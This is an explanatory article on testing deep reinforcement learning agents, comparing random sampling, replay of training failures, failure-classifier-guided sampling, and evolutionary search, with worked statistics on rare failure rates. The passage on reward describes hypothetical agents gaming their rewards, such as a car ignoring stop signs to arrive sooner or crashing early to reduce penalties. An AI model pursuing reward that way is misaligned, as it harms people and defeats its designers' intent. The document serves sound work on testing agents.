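# Finding failures in deep reinforcement learning agents: random sampling, maze search and evolutionary testing compared

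## What it means to test a reinforcement learning agent by generating environments

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over thousands of attempts, the training procedure adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which can take camera images or dozens of joint angles as input, but nobody can tell by inspecting the network where it will go wrong. An episode is one run of the agent, from a starting situation until success, failure or a time limit, and the episode's return is the sum of its rewards.

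Engineers train reinforcement learning agents to drive, park and keep robots upright, and a well-trained agent succeeds in nearly every episode. The purpose of testing is to find the episodes in which it fails. The tester sets up a situation, usually in a simulator, runs the agent and checks the outcome. The environment configuration is the group of settings that determine the starting situation, and the methods compared here differ mainly in how they choose it. The choice matters because there are far more configurations than anyone can run, and *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single simulator run can take tens of seconds. The field is young. In *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026) reviewed 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, and 57% of them appeared in 2023 and 2024.

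### The Parking task

HighwayEnv, a simple driving simulator, includes a parking task in which the agent controls throttle and steering and has to bring the car into a target spot with the right heading. Biagiola and Tonella (2023) adapted the task for testing in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, and several later studies use their version, in which a configuration consists of four settings.

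| Setting | Permitted values | Numbers needed to encode it |
|---|---|---|
| Target spot | 1 to 20 | 1 |
| Parked cars | any of the 20 spots except the target | 20 (1 for occupied, 0 for free) |
| Starting heading | from 0 up to, but not including, 1 (a full turn) | 1 |
| Starting position | x from −10 to 10, y from −5 to 5 | 2 |

In one example, the car starts at the centre, (0, 0), with heading 0. Other cars occupy spots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13, and the target is spot 20. Describing an environment this way takes 24 numbers and allows about ten million combinations of target and parked cars (20 targets times 2¹⁹ ways of filling the other spots), without counting different starting positions and headings.

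The limits in the table keep the task solvable. No agent could succeed with a parked car in the target spot, and a start too close to the parked cars would leave no room to manoeuvre. Failing an impossible configuration is not evidence against the agent, so a test generator has to discard such configurations before counting failures.

Biagiola and Tonella rely on the designers' limits to guarantee solvability. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) call a test valid only if some sequence of actions leads to success. For three simple control tasks, they also published separate agents that others can use to verify that every failure they report was avoidable. This is better evidence than a list of limits, but it requires a second agent that can solve the tests the first one failed.

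A tester can also attribute a failure to the policy by comparing two related situations. Eniser, Gros and colleagues proposed this in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022) for cases where a tester cannot tell whether a failure was the policy's fault or unavoidable. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) explains that if one situation is easier than another and the policy does worse on the easier one, the easier one exposes a bug. Suppose a Parking agent succeeds with a car in the spot beside the target but crashes once the tester removes that car. Every manoeuvre that worked before is still available, so the policy is at fault. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool, applied the method to Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Making the task easier by reducing the pole's starting angle uncovered more than 100 such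 bugs.

### What counts as a failure

A Parking episode ends when the car stands correctly in the target spot, when it hits something, or when time runs out. Xu and colleagues count it as a failure if the car collides or does not park. The automatic check that applies such a rule is the oracle. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it formally. A test case is a pair x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is the starting state and the key settles every random event in the simulator. Running policy π on x gives a trajectory τ, the list of states, actions and rewards. The oracle is then

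O(x, π) = TC(τ),

where TC returns 1 if the trajectory violates the requirement and 0 if it does not.

Without a fixed random seed, the same configuration can pass on one run and fail on the next. Lin and colleagues avoid this by running every test with the same seed. Biagiola and Tonella used two nondeterministic simulators, so they ran each configuration ten times and counted a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. This standard is lenient for a system that carries passengers, because a configuration passes even if the agent fails in four of the ten runs.

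The choice of requirement matters even more. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a Cart-Pole agent and counted a failure when the cart ran off the end of its track. They treated a falling pole as a normal end to the episode. Lin and colleagues count both events as failures, so the two studies' failure counts measure different things even though they use the same textbook task. Sunba and colleagues list underdeveloped oracles and a reliance on simple tasks among the field's main weaknesses.

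### Why reward is a poor substitute for an oracle

Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. A functional fault occurs when an episode reaches a state that breaks a requirement, whatever the return. A reward fault occurs when the return falls below a chosen threshold. Behavior that raises the return can also cause functional faults. For example, a driverless car rewarded for arriving sooner can increase its return by ignoring stop signs.

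Parking shows the same tension in its numbers. In the original version of the task, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.parking_env*, the agent pays a penalty at every step that grows with its distance from the target, and a one-off penalty of 5 for a collision. Suppose the step penalty averages 0.5. A car that hits an obstacle after ten steps ends with a return of −10. A car that circles for forty steps and then parks properly ends with −20. The crash scores better. HighwayEnv's documentation, also from the Farama Foundation, warns that negative rewards may encourage an agent to end an episode early by causing a collision, and for that reason rules them out in general; Parking has them all the same. (The original also has 28 spots and, by default, no parked cars. Biagiola and Tonella's version adds a bonus for reaching the target, which makes crashing less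 attractive by comparison.)

Averaging returns can also hide rare failures. Xu and colleagues found 132 failures (2.6%) among 5,099 Parking episodes recorded during training. When they reran 4,547 of those configurations with the finished agent, 1.4% failed. Suppose two agents each run 1,000 episodes. One parks every time, a little slowly, with a return of −12. The other parks 986 times with a return of −10 and crashes 14 times with a return of −20. The second agent's average is −10.14, so anyone choosing by average return would pick the agent that crashes.

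A heavier penalty for crashing would correct that ranking, but only if the sample contains crashes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that crashes more than once in 100 million miles would not be worth deploying, yet a test drive of a million miles would very probably contain no crash and yield an excellent average. When failures are this rare, random testing needs a very large number of trials to find them.

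Reward can also be uninformative where a tester most needs it. Lin and colleagues note that every successful Cart-Pole episode earns the same reward, so a tester can't use the score to distinguish a near failure from an easy success.

Low reward is still worth investigating. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) look for what they call optimality bugs, such as a robot arm that does its job but wastes energy. The best possible return is unknown in most tasks, so they train a second agent on the first one's test records and flag every starting state from which the second earns more. Most research on generated environments focuses on functional failures, where a requirement such as "do not hit anything" serves directly as the oracle.

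### What a tester can vary

The starting configuration is the simplest thing to change. The tester moves the car, turns it or fills some parking spots, then doesn't intervene until the episode ends. Lin and colleagues insist on not intervening, to keep the scenario authentic. Any failure then results from the agent's own actions after a legitimate start.

A tester can also alter the course of an episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues search over whole sequences of states and actions by splicing two recorded episodes together, or by changing a state partway through and letting the agent carry on. This reaches situations that would otherwise require a lucky starting state. It also creates sequences that may never happen, so they rerun the final candidates and keep only those the agent can carry out.

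Finally, a tester can alter the agent's raw sensor input without changing the environment, for instance by slightly modifying a camera image. This is called adversarial perturbation, and it tests how much the input can be disturbed before the policy fails. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that such attacks often lead to unrealistic states, and that they measure robustness to disturbance when the tester wants to know whether the agent meets its requirements. Adversarial perturbation has a large, separate literature and is outside this comparison.

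### Searching for failures

Search-based testing treats finding failures as an optimisation problem. Each candidate is a possible test, such as a Parking configuration, and a fitness function scores how close it comes to causing a failure. The oracle alone makes a bad fitness function because almost every candidate passes and gets the same score, which leaves the search no way to rank them. Testers need a graded score, such as the smallest distance between the agent's car and any obstacle during the episode.

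Mutation creates a new candidate by making a small random change to an old one. Biagiola and Tonella describe a configuration with a parked car beside the target, on which the agent failed during training but which it later learned to handle. Changing the heading from 0 to 0.5 points the agent's car the opposite way, and the trained agent may fail to make the turn. The simplest search, hill climbing, repeatedly mutates one candidate and keeps the changes that improve the fitness. It stops making progress once no small change helps, even if very different configurations would be much harder for the agent.

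A genetic algorithm reduces that risk by keeping a population of candidates and combining them. In crossover, two parents exchange parts. Take Biagiola and Tonella's example, with the settings in the order target, heading, parked cars, position:

- parent 1: 20, 0.0, {3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19}, (0.0, 0.0)
- parent 2: 15, 0.5, {1, 3, 9}, (−1.0, 7.5)

Cutting after the target and swapping the rest gives a child with target 20 and everything else from parent 2, and another with target 15 and everything else from parent 1. Both kinds of change can break the rules. A child may inherit its target from one parent and a parked car in that very spot from the other, which is why the algorithm checks validity at each step. (The published example would itself fail the check, since 7.5 exceeds the authors' own limit of 5 for y.)

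Selection then determines which candidates reproduce and which survive. A common scheme draws a few candidates at random, favours the fittest as a parent, and copies the best of the old population unchanged into the next generation. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, used populations of 50 over up to 50 generations, or roughly 2,500 scorings per search. At ten seconds per simulator run, a search would take about seven hours, so they scored candidates with a surrogate model, a learned stand-in for the simulator that needs little compute.

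### When one candidate dominates another

A tester usually has more than one goal. Bartlett and colleagues look for configurations that are likely to cause failure and that differ from those the search has already selected. The four candidates below are invented, and higher values are better in both columns.

| Candidate | Estimated failure probability | Distance from earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
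| A | 0.9 | 2 |
| B | 0.7 | 6 |
| C | 0.6 | 5 |
| D | 0.2 | 9 |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates C because it is more likely to fail and further from earlier tests. In every other pair, neither candidate dominates. For example, A is more likely to fail than B but closer to earlier tests, while D is less likely to fail than B but further from them. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, which here are A, B and D.

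Adding the objectives together would hide this difference. If the tester divides the distances by 10 and sums the two columns, B gets 1.3 and the other three all get 1.1. C then ties with A and D, although B is better than C on both objectives, so no weighting could put C first. Multi-objective search instead ranks candidates by dominance, which places C below the other three. The tester must still decide which member of the front to run. Bartlett and colleagues tried choosing the one most likely to fail, which here would be A, and the one with the best trade-off, which would most naturally be B.

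### How to judge a testing method

Uesato and colleagues judge a method that searches for failures by the number of episodes, or the time, it needs to find one, as do Lin and colleagues. This measure suits a developer who will stop and repair the agent after the first failure, but it doesn't count later failures.

Counting failures within a fixed budget covers the later ones, provided everyone agrees on what the budget includes. In the Cart-Pole experiment by Zolfagharian and colleagues, the budget is 5,441 episodes if the random runs that start the search are already available, and 6,941 if the tester has to perform those 1,500 runs. Budgets also vary widely between studies. Biagiola and Tonella generated 100 configurations per run of each method, while Xu and colleagues generated 50.

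A high failure count may come from finding one weakness repeatedly. Biagiola and Tonella therefore group similar failures into clusters, once by configuration and once by the agent's trajectory. They report how many clusters a method reaches and use entropy to measure how evenly its failures are spread across them. Twenty failures split evenly over four clusters score 2 bits, while a split of 17, 1, 1 and 1 scores about 0.85, although both reach all four clusters. Lin and colleagues also report entropy, but they compute it over all generated tests, including those the agent passed, so it measures how widely a method explores and does not directly measure how varied the failures are.

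Some testers want to know how often the agent will fail in use, which they cannot learn from a collection of hand-picked failures. Uesato and colleagues require an estimate of this rate to fall within a chosen factor of the true rate with high probability. With a factor of 2 and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, any estimate between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500 is acceptable. A method that is excellent at finding failures can still be useless for estimating their rate if it offers no way to correct for selecting hard cases.

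The last criterion for comparing methods is how much access they need to the agent and its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish white-box testing, which needs the agent's internals and its training data, from black-box testing, which needs neither, and data-box testing, which needs only the training data. A company that buys an agent from a supplier may be limited to black-box testing. It can still use random testing or the method of Lin and colleagues, which needs only a person's judgement about which starting conditions make the task hardest.

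## Random sampling and the cost of rare failures

A company with only black-box access to an agent can measure how often it fails by Monte Carlo sampling, also called random testing. The company draws configurations at random from the distribution the agent will face in use, runs the agent once on each, and divides the number of failures by the number of episodes. Researchers already evaluate most reinforcement learning agents on random episodes, as Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues point out in *Beyond Value* (2022), but they report only the average return. Counting failures takes the same episodes plus an oracle to judge whether each one failed. When failures are rare, measuring their rate this way takes many episodes.

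### The chance of seeing no failure

Call the failure rate p and the number of episodes N. The agent gets through one random episode without failing with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the chance that it gets through all of them is

P(no failure in N episodes) = (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Np),

where the approximation holds for small p. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for N:

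N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Episodes run | Example: p = 1 in 1,000 | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/p | 100 | 90% |
| 1/p | 1,000 | 37% |
| 2/p | 2,000 | 14% |
| 3/p | 3,000 | 5% |

The first failure arrives after 1/p episodes on average, so a tester who budgets for the average has more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing. (An appendix by Uesato and colleagues puts the chance of finding nothing after 2/p episodes above 50%. Their own formula gives e⁻², or about 13.5%.)

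By the same calculation, if N episodes pass without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/N. A thousand episodes without a failure therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 333. The car company that can tolerate at most one accident in 100 million miles would need about 300 million miles without an accident to have the same confidence.

### The error of the estimated rate

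Seeing one failure is easier than measuring the rate. The number of failures in N episodes has mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). Dividing by N gives an estimate of p with standard error √(p(1 − p)/N), and dividing again by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

Np is the expected number of failures, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the tester sees. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10%, however many episodes were run. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of episodes needed for a relative error of ε as about 1/(pε²). If p is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 10%, that is 100,000 episodes.

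This derivation is not specific to reinforcement learning, and recent work on other AI systems also finds that measuring rare failures takes many runs. *SCARCE* (2026), which covers image classifiers and language models, estimates that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports that directly measuring failure rates near that level in fine-tuned language models can take hundreds of thousands of runs, even at looser precision.

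With far fewer than 1/p episodes, the estimate is bound to be inaccurate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that as Np approaches zero, the probability of missing any given relative-error target approaches 1. For example, if p is 1 in 110,000 and the tester runs 1,000 episodes, the only possible estimates are 0, 1 in 1,000, 2 in 1,000 and so on. An estimate of zero wrongly implies that the agent never fails, and 1 in 1,000 is 110 times too high.

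Average return behaves much better, which may be why small evaluations have seemed adequate. Uesato and colleagues use a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, for losses that lie between 0 and a. With probability 1 − δ, the true average loss exceeds the measured one by less than ε, provided that

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

If losses lie between 0 and 1, about 600 random episodes are enough to estimate any agent's expected loss to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. For the same accuracy, this bound on the number of episodes grows with the square of the range of losses. If the loss from a crash is 100 million times the largest possible loss from an ordinary trip, the bound is 10¹⁶ times as large.

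### A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato and colleagues measured these costs on two simulated tasks, with five trained agents for each. In Driving, the agent steers a racing car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In Humanoid, the agent has to keep a jointed body standing and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The starting poses come from successful runs of a separate agent, so it is always possible to keep the body from falling.

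| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Expected episodes to the first failure, median agent | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Range over the five agents | 200 to 2,700 | 60,000 to 180,000 |
| Expected time to the first failure, median agent | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Episodes for a 95% chance of a failure (3/p), median agent | 3,000 | 330,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, at 95% confidence | 11,000 | 510,000 |

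Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes. A developer who tested the median agent for another 300,000 would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls, or 19% with the most reliable of the five agents. In a more typical test of 10,000 episodes, the median agent has a 91% chance of never falling, so the developer would probably conclude that it doesn't fall.

The last row of the table fits the theory well. For an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes, a test of 510,000 episodes contains 4.6 falls on average. The estimated fall rate is too low by more than a factor of 3 only if the tester sees zero or one fall, which happens about 5% of the time.

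Uesato and colleagues had made these agents unusually reliable for research agents. They trained the driving agent on harder tracks than those used in testing, which cut its failure rate about twentyfold, and gave the humanoid demonstrations to learn from, which cut its rate about fourfold. For Humanoid, they also tested the most reliable version of each agent. Each such improvement increases the number of random tests needed to find a failure, so random testing is least efficient for the agents closest to deployment.

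### Thirty-six agents with perfect records

The same problem arises when a developer has several agents and wants to deploy the safest. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of a humanoid agent at evenly spaced points in training, leaving out the early period when it fell often, and tried to pick the most reliable one by random testing. After 500,000 episodes in total, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

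Splitting that budget equally gives each version 10,000 episodes. By the 3/N rule, 10,000 episodes without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 3,300, so a version that falls once every 5,000 episodes could easily finish with no failures, as could one that falls once every 150,000. To find out how reliable the versions were, the researchers ran 160,000 episodes on each, which took 231 CPU-days, and two versions still had not failed. The long runs also showed that reliability rose and fell during training, so picking the last version would not have solved the problem, although it is a natural choice when average return improves steadily. Uesato and colleagues could separate the versions with a practical amount of computation only by using a learned failure predictor.

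### Replaying the failures from training

An agent usually fails many times while it is learning, and the training log records the configurations in which it failed. The easiest way to improve on random testing is to run the finished agent on those configurations first, which Uesato and colleagues call prioritised replay. During training, their humanoid's actions included deliberate random noise, which helps an agent discover new behaviour but can also make it fall. They therefore began with the failures recorded under the least noise, which were the most likely to come from the policy itself, and took the most recent ones first.

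For the median humanoid agent, replay cut the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure from 110,000 to 10,000, and it required no model training and very little code. One of the five agents, though, now succeeded in every situation where a failure had been recorded. The search went through the whole list, fell back on random sampling, and needed an expected 220,000 episodes, more than random sampling alone needed for any of the five. Replay saved no episodes on Driving. The agent had trained on harder tracks, so fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could occur in the test distribution, and none of those produced a failure.

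Without random sampling as a fallback, replay could miss some failures forever, because the list of configurations is finite and an agent can learn to handle all of them while still failing on others. Xu and colleagues provide newer evidence of how much a finished agent's failures can differ from those in the log. They reran configurations from training on Parking, on a different humanoid agent, and on DonkeyCar, where the agent drives along generated roads using camera images and fails if it leaves the road.

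| Task | Configurations rerun | Failed in training, passed when rerun | Passed in training, failed when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

About 60% of the configurations recorded as failures on Parking and Humanoid, and almost 40% on DonkeyCar, no longer failed. The last column shows a more serious problem for replay, because a tester who replays only recorded failures would never run those configurations. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since each outcome comes from a single run and the simulators are partly random. Even so, the finished DonkeyCar agent failed on 12.8% of these configurations, compared with 11.5% during training.

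Replay is still worth doing first. It takes no more runs than there are entries on the list, and any failure it confirms is a known weakness that training did not fix.

### What random sampling does well

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Each episode fails with probability p, so the expected value of the estimate is exactly p for any number of episodes. However, this holds only on average over many tests, and a single small test can still be inaccurate. If 1,000 testers each ran 1,000 episodes on the median humanoid, about 991 of them would report a failure rate of zero and nine would report 1 in 1,000 or more, so every estimate would be wrong even though their average would be about right.

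The estimate is also only as good as the distribution from which the test scenarios are drawn. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warn that no search algorithm can correct for a simulator whose images or human drivers are unrealistic. The same applies to random sampling. A parking agent that is safe in uniformly random layouts may be less safe in a real car park, where the mix of layouts can be very different.

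Within those limits, random sampling needs only black-box access, and it has no learned model that could wrongly mark a dangerous region as safe. The formulas above contain only p and N, so for the same failure rate, a configuration with 47 numbers takes no more episodes than one with two. Random sampling also finds failures in proportion to how often they would occur in use, so the most common kind tends to turn up first. Norden and colleagues complain that methods that look for any failure often return exotic scenarios that don't help engineers decide what to fix.

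Random episodes are also easy to run in parallel, because no episode depends on the result of another. Uesato and colleagues used 231 CPU-days to run 8 million episodes. That is 2.5 seconds per episode on one CPU, which matches their 77 hours for 110,000 episodes. On the 32 CPU workers that trained the humanoid, the expected wait for a fall would drop from 77 hours to about two and a half, though the total computing would stay the same.

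Because of these properties, researchers check other methods against random sampling. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that estimates of failure probability are important for certification. Uesato and colleagues checked their faster estimator against 5 million random episodes on Driving and 20 million on Humanoid. In their study of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, Norden and colleagues treated the estimate from 160,000 random simulations as the true value. They found a dangerous near miss or crash in roughly 1 of every 10,000 simulations, so their reference value rests on about 16 events and has a relative error of about 25%.

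Random sampling is the natural baseline for failure search too. If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, random sampling finds Np failures in N episodes on average. A more elaborate method has to find enough additional failures to justify its own training and computing.

### When random sampling is enough

Random sampling is enough when failures are common. The finished agents that Xu and colleagues tested fail on 1.4% of Parking configurations and 12.8% of DonkeyCar ones. At ten seconds per episode, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a failure within about 210 episodes (35 minutes) on Parking and 22 episodes (under four minutes) on DonkeyCar. Measuring the Parking failure rate to within 10% would take about 7,000 episodes, or 20 hours on one machine, which is tedious but feasible. Random sampling is less suitable for finding many different failures in few episodes. Fifty random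 Parking episodes contain 0.7 failures on average, and Xu and colleagues' random baseline found 0.5 new ones.

Norden and colleagues compared random sampling with an adaptive method that moves its samples step by step towards more dangerous traffic, giving both the same number of simulations. Random sampling was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000, and the adaptive method was more efficient for rarer ones, with up to ten times less variance. That threshold is specific to the highway scenario and the method, but other comparisons should have one too, because an adaptive search uses some of its simulations to learn where to sample.

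Fast simulation can make even very rare failures countable, and simulators have become much faster since 2018. Uesato and colleagues needed eight hours to train their humanoid to stand. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) relies on simulators that run thousands of environments at once on graphics processors (GPUs). *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) uses a simulator that runs a million cars in parallel on one GPU at 30 steps per second, with each step covering a hundredth of a second. A million ten-second drives would take 33 seconds, not counting the time to run the policy. At that speed, a tester has little reason to use a cleverer search for a failure with odds of 1 in 110,000. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites a figure of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents for driving agents produced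 with Gigaflow, a simulator that represents traffic as simple objects.

Simulators this fast are usually less realistic. The drifting simulator deliberately sacrifices some physical accuracy, and Gigaflow omits camera images. An agent that relies on cameras needs a simulator that renders their images, and such simulators are still slow. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), six copies of a household-robot simulator share one high-end GPU and together run at 1.11 times real time, or 0.86 times including start-up and idle time. If such a robot failed once in 10,000 one-minute tasks, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require about 30,000 episodes, or about 24 days on that GPU.

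## Sampling guided by a failure classifier

Drawing a random starting configuration takes almost no time, while running the agent on it can take seconds or minutes. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, therefore trained a classifier to predict from the configuration alone whether the agent would fail. They screened thousands of random configurations with it and ran the agent only on those it rated most likely to cause a failure.

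The classifier estimates the probability that the agent fails when it starts from configuration x:

f*(x) = P(failure | x).

The function f* gives a probability because random events during the episode can change the outcome. Averaging f* over the distribution of configurations gives the failure rate p. The failure predictor, f, is a learned approximation of f*. DeepMind's account of the work, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), calls f an adversarial value function. The name comes from reinforcement learning, because f gives the reward that an opponent could expect if it earned 1 each time the agent failed.

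### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

For the median humanoid, even 300,000 episodes of the finished agent from random starts would contain only about three falls. A classifier fitted to those outcomes would have too few failures to learn what makes a starting pose dangerous.

Uesato and colleagues used the training log because earlier versions of the agent failed much more often. They call this the continuation approach. Each record in the log contains a starting configuration x, the outcome, and a description θ of the version that produced it. In their experiments, θ consists of the fraction of training completed and, if the agent trained with random noise in its actions, the amount of noise. The network learns to predict failure from x and θ together. They used the last 150,000 training episodes for Driving and the last 200,000 for Humanoid, leaving out the earliest part of training,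 when the agent failed very frequently.

A simplified case shows why old failures can help. Suppose the failure probability splits into two factors,

f*(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ),

where g measures how difficult a start is and h measures how weak the agent is. Suppose also that an early version fails once in 500 episodes and the finished agent once in 50,000. A log of 100,000 episodes from the early version contains about 200 failures, while the same number from the finished agent contains two. Since g is the same for both, the tester can learn it from the 200.

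The factor h for the finished agent remains uncertain because that agent hardly ever fails, but the tester does not need to know it. Multiplying every prediction by the same number does not change the ranking of configurations, and the number cancels out of the failure-rate estimate described below. A predictor can therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 about how often the agent fails and still be useful, as long as it correctly identifies which configurations are more likely to cause failures.

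Real failures are not so clearly separated. A neural network can learn that some starting states become easy sooner than others, but only if the log contains enough examples.

### Searching for a failure

If the tester had f* itself, the quickest strategy would be to find the most dangerous configuration and run it again and again until the agent failed. With a learned predictor this could go badly wrong, because the highest-rated configuration may be one that the agent handles every time. Uesato and colleagues therefore take fresh random candidates for every episode:

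1. Draw n configurations at random from the distribution the agent should handle.
2. Compute f for each and select the highest.
3. Run the agent on that configuration. Stop if it fails, and otherwise return to step 1.

They used 1,000 candidates per episode for Driving and 10,000 for Humanoid. The table gives results for the median of five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Expected episodes to a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
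| Expected episodes to a failure, guided sampling | 5 | 33 |
| Range over the five agents, guided sampling | 3 to 11 | 19 to 56 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Expected search time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Expected search time, guided sampling | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Overall speed-up, including that training | 27-fold | 61-fold |

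The speed-up in time is much smaller than the reduction in episodes, mainly because the predictor takes time to train, but it has to be trained only once. Finding ten humanoid failures would take about 130 minutes with guided sampling and 770 hours with random testing, a 355-fold difference. However, those ten failures might all be versions of the same fall, and Uesato and colleagues measured only the episodes and time needed to find one. Biagiola and Tonella later compared guided sampling with their own search on the number and variety of failures.

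The number of candidates limits how much guided sampling can gain. The failure probabilities of n random configurations add up to np on average, and the selected configuration's failure probability can't exceed this sum. The search therefore needs at least 1/(np) episodes on average, even with a perfect predictor. Uesato and colleagues varied n tenfold in each direction, so the humanoid results can be compared with this limit.

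| Candidates per episode | Fewest possible episodes, 1/(np) | Measured, median agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 | 173 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

The predictor came close to the best possible result with 1,000 candidates but needed ten times the minimum with 100,000, so its mistakes among the highest-rated configurations were starting to matter. More candidates still helped, so a tester with a slow simulator should use as many as the predictor can score in a reasonable time.

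### Estimating the failure rate

To estimate how often the agent will fail in use, the tester has to correct for the selection of dangerous starts, which can be done with importance sampling. The tester draws starts from a distribution that favours dangerous ones, called the proposal, and weights each failure by the start's original probability divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal draws a start ten times as often as it would normally occur, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure.

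Uesato and colleagues carry this out in four steps:

1. Draw a configuration x from the original distribution. Accept it with probability √f(x), and otherwise discard it and draw again. This is called rejection sampling.
2. Run the agent on the accepted configuration. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
3. Repeat until the simulator budget of T episodes runs out, then divide the total by T.
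4. Multiply the result by the average of √f over a large set of fresh random configurations, which needs no simulator.

The estimate is unbiased for any predictor that gives every configuration some chance of acceptance, although an inaccurate predictor makes it more variable.

The square root comes from minimising that variability. Write p_X for the original density and q for the proposal. An episode contributes U, which is p_X/q if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average of U is p whatever the proposal, so the variance depends only on the average of U². Because a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, squaring does not change the outcome, and

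E[U²] = Σ p_X(x)² f*(x) / q(x).

Moving a little probability from one start to another can reduce this sum unless p_X² f*/q² is the same for both. At the minimum, this ratio is therefore the same for every start, so q is proportional to p_X √f*.

Taking the square root of f* matters only when the same start sometimes leads to failure and sometimes doesn't. If every start either always failed or never failed, f* would be 1 or 0, which the square root leaves unchanged, and the best proposal would draw only failing starts.

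### A worked example

Suppose 99.9% of starts are easy and fail with probability 0.000001, while the other 0.1% are hard and fail with probability 0.25. The overall failure rate is 0.000251, or about 1 in 4,000.

| | Easy starts | Hard starts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all starts | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Failure probability | 0.000001 | 0.25 |
| Square root of the failure probability | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Share times square root | 0.000999 | 0.0005 |
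| Share of episodes under the best proposal | 67% | 33% |
| Weight of one failure | 1.5 | 0.003 |

The best proposal draws a third of its episodes from starts that make up a thousandth of the distribution. Its variance per episode is 0.001499² − 0.000251², or about 0.0000022, which is 115 times lower than the 0.000251 of random sampling. A thousand guided episodes give a relative error of 19%, and random sampling would need 115,000 episodes to match it. Rejection sampling accepts only 0.15% of its draws here, so the predictor has to score about 670 configurations for each one the agent runs.

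It may seem wasteful to spend two thirds of the episodes on starts that almost never fail. A proposal proportional to f* itself would put 99.6% of them on the hard starts. Its variance, though, is exactly that of random sampling, because the few episodes left for easy starts have to represent 99.9% of the distribution. One failure there would have a weight of 251. In a test of 1,000 episodes, it would raise the estimate by 0.25, a thousand times the true rate, while the same failure under the square-root proposal would add only 0.0015. (It would happen only once in about 250 million episodes. Nearly every test would miss it and come out 0.4% too low, so the huge variance would do little harm in this particular case.)

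On the two real tasks, Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Guided sampling needed 750 episodes on Driving and 15,000 on Humanoid, while random sampling needed 11,000 and 510,000. The reductions were 14-fold and 34-fold, far below the 3,100-fold reduction for failure search on Humanoid. An estimate of the failure rate has to account for every kind of failure, whereas failure search can stop after finding the most predictable one.

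They also used guided estimation to choose among the 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent. The version they chose was more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing with the same number of episodes.

### When the predictor is wrong

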